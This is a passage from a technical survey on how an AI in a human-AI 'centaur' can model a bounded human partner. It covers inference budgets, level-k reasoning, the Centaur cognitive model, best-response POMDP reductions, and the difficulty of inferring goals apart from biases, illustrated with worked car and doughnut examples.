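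### A limited budget for thinking

A person can know the odds and care about the future but still not have time to find the best action. The Boltzmann rule can't represent this properly, because it bases the probability of an action only on how good the action is, not on how hard it is to find.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with an agent in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. When both are easy to find, the agent walks to the orange star. When the orange star is harder to find, the agent settles for the blue one, even though the path to the orange star is not any longer. The Boltzmann rule predicts the same behaviour in both mazes.

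Their alternative gives each person an inference budget n, the number of search steps they can run before acting. In the maze, someone with budget n looks at all the positions they could reach in n moves, gives each a rough score based on the nearby exits, and favours the first move that leads to the highest-scoring position. Budgets can vary from one decision to the next, so the modeller infers a probability distribution over n for each person or group.

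Jacob and colleagues avoid running a separate search for every possible budget n by restricting the method to "anytime" algorithms, which can stop at any point and return an answer. A search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19, so a single run also gives the predictions for all the smaller budgets.

In a centaur, the human's budget would predict which good proposals they reject. If a chess engine proposes a sacrifice that wins in six moves, a player who searches two moves ahead sees only a lost piece and overrides the engine. The same player would accept a blunder that is punished six moves later. An AI with a noise model would treat both mistakes as random, but an AI that knew the budget could expect them. Jacob and colleagues suggest that knowing the budget might also allow targeted help, such as a hint about the first move towards the orange star.

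They first tested the method on simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. This was an easy test, because the data came from the same kind of model that the method assumes.

Human chess was harder. Using about 75,000 moves from games between people, they modelled each player as running a tree search of n evaluations, and inferred budgets for groups of players with similar ratings. The model predicted 44.17% of moves. A model with the same search that instead fitted how far players explore beyond their first instincts predicted 43.77%, and one that imitated people without any search predicted 42.06%. The budget therefore adds little predictive accuracy. Better evidence that it measures something real is that the inferred budgets were larger for stronger players,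 for players facing stronger opponents, and in games with more time per move. (Human limits need not concern search. *More Than Irrational* models memory that decays.)

### How far the human reasons about the AI

In the model so far, the human hardly reasons about the AI. But if the car turns off early, a perceptive passenger may work out that it predicts they will give in to the doughnut, and the car could in turn take this into account.

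Level-k models stop this regress at a finite depth. A level-0 player acts without modelling the other, a level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 player, and so on. The machine-optimistic human is roughly level 1, since they expect the AI to follow a fixed policy (the human's own) and not to model them. The AI that plans around this human is then level 2. Oddly, this human never updates their expectations. Even after overriding the car at ten junctions in a row, they still expect it to agree with them at the eleventh.

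Interactive POMDPs (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, 2005) do the same for planning over many steps. The hidden state includes a model of the other player, who may have beliefs about the first player's model, and so on to a fixed depth. The computation required grows quickly with depth. If each level has ten candidate models of the level below, three levels have a thousand combinations. Çelikok and colleagues say that a recursion of fixed depth would still be tractable within their approach.

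A realistic model of a human may need little depth of recursive reasoning. Çelikok and colleagues cite Doshi, Qu and colleagues (2010), *Modeling recursive reasoning by humans using empirically informed interactive POMDPs*, as evidence that people on average don't recurse very far. Jacob and colleagues provide more evidence from a game in which a speaker describes one of three colour patches and a listener must pick it out. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple". A speaker who imagines how the listener will interpret the word may call it "blue" if another patch could also pass for purple. Jacob and colleagues treated the number of steps of such reasoning as the budget and fitted it to 948 games between people, about 47,000 rounds in all.

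The weakest players looked entirely literal, while the stronger ones were a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who imagined the listener. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the rounds by difficulty instead, only the hardest rounds showed any reasoning about the listener. But all the models predicted the speaker's target about equally well. The model with inferred reasoning depths scored 84.0% when it grouped players by skill and 82.7% when it grouped rounds by difficulty, compared with 83.3% for a purely literal model. The pattern makes sense, but it is weak evidence about how deeply people reason, and describing colours to a partner isn't much like deciding whether to overrule a machine.

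Even shallow reasoning about the AI could change how people override. Suppose the gap is 0.15, the override cost is 0.20, and the car will propose the same detour on ten trips unless someone corrects it. The machine-optimistic human accepts every time and loses 1.5 by their own reckoning. A human who knows that the car learns would override on the first trip, incur the 0.20, and get their preferred route on all ten. A car that assumed this human was machine-optimistic would then infer an override cost below 0.15. That estimate would be wrong, but the car would have learned to stop proposing the detour, as the human wanted.

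### Models learned from data

In all these models, a researcher decides in advance what form the human's limits can take. The alternative is to train a large model on human choices, so that it learns the regularities from data. Binz and colleagues built the best-known example, *Centaur* (2024), by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The dataset covers more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They report that Centaur predicts the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models, and that it generalises to new cover stories, altered tasks and new domains.

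A centaur's AI could use such a model to estimate how likely an override is in any situation that can be described in words, without anyone deciding beforehand whether the passenger is affected by discounting, fear or lack of time. Binz and colleagues also claim that Centaur's internal representations became more like human brain activity after training, and they present the model as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

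Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that matching human choices does not show that Centaur works as a human mind does. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so a good match is unsurprising, and very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. They call inferring a human-like mechanism from matching behaviour the "ascription fallacy".

To support the argument, Da Pelo and colleagues used the two-step task, a standard experiment on learning. Participants choose one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. They then choose one of two aliens, whose odds of having treasure drift over time. Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general-purpose language models a document about the task's rewards to consult, but no training on human choices. They scored each model by the average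 negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual choices. Lower scores are better, and giving both options equal probability scores 0.693.

| Model | Score on the two-step task |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Best general-purpose model with the document (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.54 |
| Worst general-purpose model with the document (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.58 |
| Hand-built learning model | 0.61 |
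| Llama 3.1, without Centaur's extra training | 0.63 |

A score of 0.51 means Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 60% on a typical decision, compared with 58% for the best general-purpose model and 54% for the hand-built one.

This comparison is shaky, and Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't like for like. Binz and colleagues could read Centaur's probabilities directly, but Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate theirs by asking each model the same question 150 times and counting the answers. They did this at a temperature of zero, where a model normally repeats its top answer, so the counts may not reflect its real probabilities. When they removed the current trial's reward information from the document, the scores of the two models they report rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to guessing. The good scores therefore depended heavily on what was in the document,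 which makes them weaker evidence about whether training on human choices is unnecessary.

The argument about mechanism doesn't depend on those scores. Da Pelo and colleagues list what theories of human learning require for this task and check whether Centaur has it. For example, Centaur's weights don't change as feedback arrives, and it can look back over the whole session, whereas people hold about three or four items in working memory. Centaur arguably learns by reading a growing record of the session instead. That may be enough to match people's choices, but it leaves little support for the claim that Centaur's mechanisms are human-like.

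In familiar situations, the mechanism behind a person's choices probably matters little to an AI that only has to predict overrides. But a model that has learned regularities in past choices may fail without warning on proposals that are new to the person. Psych-101's categories include decision-making, memory and learning, but none is specifically about responding to a machine's proposals. A hand-built model can fail on new proposals too, but its assumptions are visible, so a designer can guess where it will go wrong.

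The more serious difficulty is that the AI has to help the passenger as well as predict them. A prediction that the passenger will stop for a doughnut 80% of the time fits a lapse they will regret as well as it fits a real love of doughnuts. The car should take the detour in the first case and drive to the shop in the second. A hand-built model keeps the reward separate from γ, so it can at least represent the difference, although the AI still has to find out which case applies. Hand-built models also need little compute. Çelikok and colleagues solved up to 2,000 candidate humans in advance and ran their experiments on a laptop, while a planner that used Centaur would have to query a 70-billion-parameter model for each human response it simulated.

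The two approaches can be combined. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes a method in which researchers revise an interpretable model of a task until it predicts people nearly as well as Centaur does. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports on GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes cognitive models as short programs with adjustable parameters. These programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best handcrafted models. This looks like the most useful direction for human-AI centaurs, because such a program would give the AI parameters to infer, as γ and c_h do now, without limiting it to the kinds of human a researcher had thought of. However, the results so far concern choices in psychology experiments, and a program that predicts those well may still be poor at predicting when a passenger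 will take the wheel.

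## How the AI's side of the game becomes a planning problem

Once the AI has a rule that predicts its passenger's responses, it can plan as if the passenger were part of the environment. A turn may fail because a lane is closed or because the passenger takes the wheel, and in both cases the AI mainly needs to know how likely it is to end up somewhere else. Çelikok and colleagues use this idea to turn the AI's half of the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. The construction comes from *Best Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Systems with State Uncertainty* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2014), which allows any number of other agents, though a centaur needs only one, the human.

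### A model of the other player

The AI first needs a description of the human that is complete enough to simulate. It has six parts:

m_h = (A_h, Ω_h, 𝓘_h, π_h, β_h, I_h)

- A_h is the set of actions. For the passenger, these are the possible turns and noop.
- Ω_h is the set of observations, meaning everything the passenger might see, including the AI's proposal.
- 𝓘_h is the set of internal states. An internal state holds whatever affects the passenger's next response, such as their belief about the road and the proposal they have just seen.
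- π_h is the policy, which gives the probability of each action in each internal state.
- β_h is the belief update, which gives the probability of each next internal state from the current one, the latest action and the latest observation.
- I_h is the internal state the passenger is in now.

This format assumes very little about the person. The passenger's policy can be a look-up table or a program that solves their planning problem before every response, and they don't have to be rational. The machine-optimistic human's internal state contains a belief about the world, the AI's proposal, and whether the perceived loss exceeds the override cost. In *When not to help*, the hidden state includes how engaged the person is and whether they are following advice, while the AI observes only the task and the person's decisions.

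### Making the human part of the state

The AI can't see the other player's internal state, I_h, but a POMDP is designed for planning with hidden quantities. Oliehoek and Amato therefore combine I_h with the state of the world, s, into a larger state, s̄ = (s, I_h). A map with 30 squares and a passenger with two possible internal states gives 60 combined states.

The AI now needs the probability of moving from one combined state to another. For a planner i and another agent j, Oliehoek and Amato's equation is

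D(s̄′, o_i | s̄, a_i) = Σ_{a_j, o_j} π_j(a_j | I_j) · T(s′ | s, a_i, a_j) · O(o_i, o_j | s′, a_i, a_j) · β_j(I_j′ | I_j, a_j, o_j)

The left side is the probability that the planner's action a_i leads to the combined state s̄′ and the observation o_i. The four factors on the right follow the order of events:

1. The other agent, in internal state I_j, takes action a_j.
2. The two actions move the world from s to s′.
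3. The planner observes o_i and the other agent observes o_j.
4. The other agent's internal state changes to I_j′ because of what they did and saw.

Multiplying the factors gives the probability of one sequence of events. Because a_j and o_j are unknown in advance, the planner sums the probabilities over all their possible values.

The centaur's rules simplify this. Only the executed action a_c affects the world, so it replaces the pair of actions:

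D(s̄′, o_m | s̄, a_m) = Σ_{a_h, o_h} π_h(a_h | I_h) · T_m(s′ | s, a_c) · O(o_h, o_m | s̄′, a_c) · β_h(I_h′ | I_h, a_c, o_h)

As before, a_c equals a_m if the human plays noop and a_h if they override. The human sees the proposal a_m before responding, so a_m is part of I_h and also influences the first factor. T_m is the AI's own model of the world's dynamics and may be wrong. The AI's observation o_m includes the human's response, but the AI receives this observation only after committing to a proposal.

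The reward is an average over the same responses:

R̄(s̄, a_m) = Σ_{a_h} π_h(a_h | I_h) · (R_m(s, a_c) − 𝟙[a_h ≠ noop] · c_m(s, a_h))

These states, actions, observations, dynamics and rewards define a complete POMDP for the AI. Any policy earns the same expected reward in this POMDP as in the game against the modelled human, because both produce the same sequences of events with the same probabilities. The policy that solves the POMDP is therefore the AI's best response. Oliehoek and Amato call this construction a best-response model.

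The same reduction works under other rules of interaction. De Peuter and Kaski's formula for advice is a shorter version of the sum, because their assistant can see the state of the world and treats the person's goals and biases as constant. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) apply the reduction to an assistance game in Minecraft, a building game. They fix a model of the human and treat the structure the human wants to build, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, as a hidden part of the state of a POMDP. They credit the general result for assistance games to Shah and colleagues (2020).

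### One step in numbers

A small invented example shows how the sum works. The car can be on the street with the doughnut shop or on a back road, and it is currently on the back road. The car follows the executed choice of road 90% of the time, and otherwise roadworks divert it to the other road. A patient passenger overrides a proposal to stay on the back road 10% of the time, and an impatient one does so 80% of the time. The AI assigns a probability of 0.6 to its passenger being patient and 0.4 to its passenger being impatient.

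The AI proposes staying on the back road. A patient passenger may accept, and roadworks may then divert the car to the shop street (0.9 × 0.1), or the passenger may override the AI and the turn may work (0.1 × 0.9). The car therefore reaches the shop street with probability 0.18. With an impatient passenger, the probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74.

| | Patient | Impatient | Average under the AI's belief |
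|---|---|---|---|
| AI's belief before the proposal | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| Chance of an override | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Chance of reaching the shop street | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| AI's belief after an override | 0.16 | 0.84 | |
| AI's belief after an acceptance | 0.87 | 0.13 | |

For planning, "propose the back road" is thus an action with a 40% chance of leading to the doughnut shop.

Suppose the passenger overrides and the car reaches the shop street. The AI now knows that the car is on the shop street and believes that the passenger is impatient with probability 0.32/0.38, or about 0.84. The car's arrival adds no information about the passenger beyond the override, because the roadworks affect a turn in the same way whoever chose it. If the car later returns to the back road and the AI makes the same proposal, the chance of reaching the shop street will be about 65%. This differs from the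 earlier chance only because the AI's belief about the passenger has changed.

### When the AI doesn't know the human's rule

In the example, the AI knew how each type of passenger responds and only had to work out which type it was carrying. Usually it won't know the response rates, 10% and 80% in the example, either. Not knowing how the passenger responds then has the same effect as not knowing the roads, because in both cases the AI doesn't know where a proposal will lead. Methods for planning with unknown dynamics therefore also work when the AI doesn't know how the human responds.

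#### Counting what happens

The most general method is to count. For each combined state and proposal, the AI keeps a number χ for every possible result, meaning every pair of next state and observation. It estimates the probability of a result as that result's share of the total:

D_χ(s̄′, o | s̄, a) = χ(s̄, a, s̄′, o) / Σ_{s̄″, o″} χ(s̄, a, s̄″, o″)

After each transition, the matching count goes up by one. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. If the AI starts with a count of 1 for each of the two roads and the car then reaches the shop street, its estimate for that street rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If it had started with 100 for each, the estimate would rise only to 101/201. The ratio of the starting counts therefore sets the AI's first guess, and their size sets its confidence in that guess.

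Oliehoek and Amato's main observation is that π_h and β_h no longer appear in these dynamics. The counts cover the combined effect of the roads and the passenger, so the AI doesn't need to know either separately. The reward still depends on the human's action, but the planner can store the human's last action in the internal state and compute the reward from it.

The AI doesn't see the human's internal state, so it can't be sure which count to raise. The table of counts therefore also becomes part of the hidden state, and the AI keeps a belief over possible tables. This gives a Bayes-adaptive POMDP. A plan in this model accounts for how each proposal will change the AI's later beliefs, so it may include a proposal that does slightly worse now but reveals more about the passenger. An optimal plan makes the best trade-off between learning and earning reward, given the AI's prior.

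There are infinitely many possible tables, so the AI has to approximate the solution, usually by tree search. The AI also isn't guaranteed to learn the true probabilities. The ratios in the true table converge to them, but Oliehoek and Amato warn that the AI's belief about the table might not converge.

#### Keeping a distribution over task models

Counting ignores most of what the AI knows. If the human is machine-optimistic, their responses follow from their subjective task model (STM) and override cost. Çelikok and colleagues therefore replace the table of counts with a probability distribution μ over possible task models, where θ stands for the parameters of that distribution. In the equation for the centaur's dynamics, the factors for what the human does and sees become an average over these models:

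∫ O_h(o_h | s̄′, a_c, STM) · π_h(a_h | I_h, STM) dμ(STM; θ)

For each candidate task model, the AI predicts what a human with that model would do and see, then weights the predictions by how plausible each candidate is. T_m remains a separate factor, so the AI keeps its existing knowledge of the roads.

This version needs less data because it has fewer unknowns and each observation informs more predictions. On a map with 30 squares and four possible proposals, a counting AI has to estimate 120 sets of probabilities, even if the human's internal state never changes. In the doughnut simulation, the structured version has two unknowns, the passenger's discounting parameter γ and override cost c_h. An override at one junction makes some pairs of values less plausible, which changes the AI's predictions at every other junction, whereas a counting AI would learn only about that junction.

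Oliehoek and Amato's experiments suggest that counting can be slow. In one test, an agent with little initial information about another agent had to find it on a grid of just four squares and stay with it. After 250 episodes of five steps each, the agent had improved but was still not close to the best possible score. In Çelikok and colleagues' food-gathering simulation, by contrast, the AI identified the simulated human within about ten steps. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differ and the second AI started with a set of candidates that covered the simulated human well.

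*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, notes that a learner among several agents needs a distribution over the other agents' policies as well as over the world, and that certain structural assumptions about the domain can make this tractable. Those assumptions may be wrong. An AI with a set of candidate task models can't learn a pattern of responses that none of them produces, however long it watches, whereas counting responses can eventually fit any fixed pattern, given suitable internal states.

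Zhu and colleagues use an especially simple structured version for a person who accepts or rejects an AI's edits. An accepted edit becomes the new draft, and a rejected one leaves the old draft in place. Once the response is known, the next state is certain, so the person is the only source of uncertainty about the dynamics. If z stands for the person's preferences and limits, the AI updates its belief after a response y to an edit s̃ of draft s by

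b′(z) ∝ P(y | s, s̃, z) · b(z)

Unlike the AI in a centaur, Zhu and colleagues' AI is also uncertain about its reward, because its goal is to produce a final draft that the person values.

### What the reduction assumes

The human must follow a fixed rule, but the AI doesn't need to know it. The human's mood, attention and beliefs may all change, as long as they change according to β_h and β_h itself stays the same.

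Oliehoek and Amato show that a slightly wrong rule does limited harm. Suppose that the modelled and true probabilities of every human action differ by at most ε in every internal state. The expected total reward of any plan then changes by at most

ε · |A_h| · (λ − λᵗ) · ‖R‖ / (1 − λ)²

where |A_h| is the number of actions available to the human, λ is the discount factor, t is the number of steps left and ‖R‖ is the size of the largest reward for one step. This is reassuring in principle but weak in practice. With five possible responses, λ = 0.95 and a long task, an error of one percentage point could change the total by up to 19 times the largest reward, and the total itself can't exceed 20 times that reward.

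The mutual modelling also has to stop at some depth. Çelikok and colleagues define a best-response model of the human in which the hidden state includes the AI's internal state. The human already sees the current proposal, so they would need the AI's policy only to predict the next one. Under the machine-optimistic assumption, the human makes this prediction using their own preferred policy in place of the AI's. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) uses level-k models instead, starting from a human who plans without considering the robot's contribution.

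The car's policy is a best response to its model of the passenger, but the two players' policies generally don't form an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the other's, and a machine-optimistic passenger isn't best-responding to the car's actual policy. Game theorists who look for an equilibrium usually assume that all players are rational and that everyone knows it. Computing a best response avoids this assumption, which is a strong one to make about a human passenger.

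A player's best response to a partner can lead to a worse result than the two could achieve together. Suppose two cooks get 10 points if both make soup, 6 if both make salad and nothing if they make different dishes. If one cook always makes salad, the other's best response is to make salad too, for 6 points. Solving an assistance game, as defined in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, would have both make soup, which is useful only if the cook who always makes salad is willing to change.

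### If the human learns

People change, and in principle the reduction can handle this. Oliehoek and Amato point out that any learning procedure fits their format if the internal state contains everything the person has learned. In the food-gathering task, I_h could include the human's exaggerated fear of diagonal moves, and β_h could reduce that fear a little after each successful move. The AI would have a reason to propose a diagonal move early, because success would make the human more willing to accept later ones.

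The number of internal states makes the problem difficult. Tracking a passenger's trust in the car on a ten-point scale multiplies the number of combined states by ten. Tracking the passenger's memory of the last ten proposals, each of them one of four turns, multiplies it by more than a million. For the counting version, Oliehoek and Amato suggest, but don't test, an approach that needs less computation, which is to discount old counts so that recent behaviour matters more. This should help the AI follow changes in the passenger, but it wouldn't let the AI predict how its own proposals will cause them.

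*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI that treats a learning human as fixed can fail to settle on a way of working with them. Each side adapts to what the other was doing before, so the pair may drift or oscillate. If the two cooks each switch to the dish the other made last time, they can keep making different dishes indefinitely. The centaur's rules prevent this failure because the human sees the proposal before responding, but a slower version is still possible, in which the passenger changes their habits in response to the car while the car is still planning around the old ones.

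No learning method can solve this for every possible partner. Biswas and colleagues cite a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek, in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022), that no algorithm can guarantee cooperation with all adaptive partners in repeated coordination games. Some assumption about how people adapt is therefore unavoidable. Biswas and colleagues assume that the human reasons about the AI to a limited depth, and they train their AI in stages:

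1. They write several fixed robot policies that ignore the partner.
2. They train simulated humans to adapt to those policies, then stop these humans' training.
3. They train the final robot with the simulated humans, without telling it which one it has been paired with.

The simulated humans adapt during play, but their rules for adapting no longer change, so the final robot again faces a fixed but unknown rule. Biswas and colleagues tested the robot in a cooking game where two players had to agree on one of three recipes without communicating. It did better than existing methods, both with adaptive agents it had not encountered before and in a study with 25 people. This is encouraging evidence for modelling how a partner adapts, although the study was small and the game had no proposals or overrides. Biswas and colleagues concede that real people may adapt without reasoning about their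 partner.

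## Inferring the human's goals, constraints and limits

The AI in a centaur has to infer what the human is like before it can plan around them. It may be unsure about the human's goal, how burdensome they find an override, how steeply they discount the future, what they believe about the world, and how well they remember what they have seen. Each of these affects the human's behaviour differently.

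| What the AI doesn't know | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Goal | The action the human chooses when they override |
| Override cost (c_h) | The size of the losses they put up with |
| Time preference (γ) | Accepting a detour early but overriding the same detour late |
| Beliefs about the world (such as ε) | Avoiding moves that are safer than they think |
| Memory | Going back to check something they have already seen |

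The AI can learn from the human's acceptances, overrides and unassisted actions. It learns little from an acceptance, which under the machine-optimistic rule means only that the perceived loss was no bigger than c_h. A passenger who accepts may like the proposal or may not find objecting worth the effort. An override shows that the perceived loss was bigger than c_h and also which action the human ranks first. Actions the human takes alone show their ranking unaffected by c_h, but the AI sees these only when it isn't proposing anything.

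### A worked update

Suppose the car knows that its passenger wants to reach the vegan restaurant quickly and is unsure only about the override cost, which could be 0.05 or 0.30 with equal probability. The car proposes a detour that loses 0.15 by the passenger's reckoning. It predicts the response with a noisy choice rule:

P(override) = σ(10(loss − cost))

A passenger with a cost of 0.05 overrides with probability σ(1), or 0.73. A passenger with a cost of 0.30 does so with probability σ(−1.5), or 0.18. If the passenger overrides, the car's belief in the lower cost becomes

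0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.18) = 0.80

A second override raises the belief to 0.94. If the passenger instead accepts the detour the second time, the belief falls to 0.57, because a passenger with the higher cost is about three times as likely to accept.

The car had ignored a third possibility, that the passenger wants a doughnut and has an override cost of 0.30. The detour then loses 0.40, which again exceeds the cost by 0.10, so the probability of an override is again 0.73. With equal priors on all three hypotheses, the car's beliefs change as follows.

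| Hypothesis | Loss | Cost | P(override) | Belief after 1 override | After 2 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan meal, low cost | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Vegan meal, high cost | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Doughnut, high cost | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The car soon rules out a vegan-seeking passenger with a high cost, but it never learns whether its passenger wants the vegan meal or the doughnut, even though the two passengers need different help. Each response is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value however often the car repeats the proposal. The replacement action doesn't distinguish them either, because both passengers take the road past the shop.

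### Why behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes

The car could distinguish these two passengers by proposing to stop at the doughnut shop instead. That stop loses 0.40 for the passenger who wants the vegan meal and nothing for the one who wants a doughnut. The first would override the proposal 97% of the time and the second 5%, so a single response is nearly enough to tell them apart.

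But this works only because the car assumes that the override cost is the same in both places. The definitions in Çelikok and colleagues allow c_h to vary with the situation. If the car let it vary freely from junction to junction, and looked only at whether the passenger overrides, any goal could fit any record. Where the passenger overrides 73% of the time, a goal fits as long as c_h at that junction is 0.10 below the loss that the goal implies. (Some of these costs would have to be negative.)

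Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). Even with enough data to know π perfectly, the observer can't rule out any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and returns π.

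Take a passenger who stops at the doughnut shop on every trip. Three strange explanations fit this passenger, and would fit anyone else:

- They want nothing, and drive by a fixed routine.
- At every moment they want to do exactly what they are doing, and they succeed perfectly.
- At every moment they want to avoid what they are doing, and they always fail.

An AI that believed the second explanation would see no reason to help, and one that believed the third would try to undo everything the passenger did. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an AI with no assumptions about the planner can't hedge against being wrong. For any policy it follows, there is a reward function under which its regret (the value lost compared with the best policy) is at least half the worst regret possible.

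Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three strange ones, because they are among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. In any explanation that fits, running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The three strange explanations are barely longer than the policy. For the first, the program needs only the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward.

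A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step from examples and state it as a conjecture. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

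They also show, without relying on the conjecture, that reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a passenger who wants the vegan meal and usually pursues it from one who hates it and usually fails to avoid it.

People still judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. For example, the passenger's regret suggests that the doughnut was a lapse only if the observer already assumes that people tend to regret their mistakes and not their successes.

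### Gaps that remain when the human is rational

Assuming that the human is rational apart from some noise rules out the strangest explanations of their behaviour, but some ambiguity remains. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both fields assume that people maximise expected reward, yet in both, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

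Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If every loss and cost doubles while the noise parameter κ halves, the override probabilities and the human's ranking of actions stay the same. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, describes this trade-off between the scale of rewards and the scale of noise. Another ambiguity arises because a driver's choices don't change if they get a bonus for reaching a place and lose it when they leave, with a suitable adjustment for discounting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) deals with this by normalising the reward, which means fixing by convention what the choices don't determine.

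*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a reward learned with an incomplete model can include the person's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences. Suppose a driver avoids a bridge because they think it is closed. An AI that doesn't model this belief would conclude that they dislike the bridge, and would keep avoiding it even after the driver learned it was open.

The difficulty remains even when the AI models the human's beliefs explicitly, because behaviour only partly identifies them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this problem for AI agents, looking for the set of actions an agent might take in a new situation under any world model that fits its past behaviour. A centaur's AI could treat its human the same way and look for a proposal that turns out acceptably under all the beliefs the human might hold.

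An ambiguous reward can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16–24%. Any reward that predicts travellers' choices may be good enough for recommending routes to similar travellers on similar roads. But if most of those travellers regularly stopped for doughnuts and regretted it, the same method would presumably learn to recommend routes that pass the doughnut shop.

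### What can break the tie

The simplest remedy is to restrict the family of models. In Çelikok and colleagues' simulations, the AI already knows the goal and assumes the override cost is constant, so it has only two numbers to infer, c_h and either γ or ε. The simulations therefore test whether an AI can infer a human's limits and override cost, but not whether it can infer their goal at the same time.

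When only some reward functions are considered, a person's limits can produce behaviour that none of them explains. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) generated 100 drives by a simulated driver whose attention to ice and traffic cones was biased. It then looked for the combination of rewards, noise and discounting that best explained the drives without any limit on attention, but even the best combination couldn't capture the driver's behaviour. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who allow any reward function, including one that simply rewards the driver for whatever they did.

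Knowing a person's bias can even make their goal easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is bigger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to get the bigger one, but an AI can infer that preference only if it knows the person is an optimist.

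#### Learning the biases

Designers often don't know which biases a person has, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred goal. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who allows a month for a paper, expects to need two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An AI that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

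Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. Armstrong and Mindermann's result meant that Shah's team had to assume something, so they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough by itself, since someone who always minimises the opposite reward also plans consistently. They therefore tested two additional assumptions separately.

An AI can infer a person's reward while learning how they plan if it makes one of two assumptions. The first is that it knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. It learns a model of the person's planning from those tasks, then uses the model to infer the reward in the others. For example, a car might first watch its passenger on trips where they had stated their goal. The second assumption is that the person is close to optimal. The AI first trains its planning model on simulated optimal behaviour,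 then adjusts the model and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated person moving around a 14-by-14 grid with seven rewarding or penalising squares. Some were optimal, while others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a short distance ahead, or misjudged the probability of slipping. Each kind also had a noisy version. The AI saw 8,000 policies, inferred the rewards and planned with them. Its score was the reward its plan earned, as a percentage of the best possible reward.

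| What the AI assumes about the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0 |
| The person is optimal apart from Boltzmann noise | 79.7 |
| Learned, with known rewards in 7,000 tasks | 89.5 |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 2.6 |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without either assumption, the AI's inferred rewards were almost useless.

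All five versions represented the planner with a neural network, which plans only approximately, and this complicates the success of the two learning methods. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the score for people who really were optimal rose to 98.1, compared with 86.9 for the method with known rewards. The exact planner also scored 96.1 for naive hyperbolic discounters, despite its wrong assumption about them, while the method with known rewards scored 91.1. In many of these grids, a biased person still ends up at the best square, and the AI mostly needs to know which square that is.

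When naive discounters also chose noisily, the exact planner's score fell to 47.7, while the method with known rewards reached 98.5. Shah and colleagues conclude that AI systems will need a middle way between flexible learning and built-in knowledge of human biases. These results support that conclusion, but only for simulated people on small grids.

#### Asking better questions

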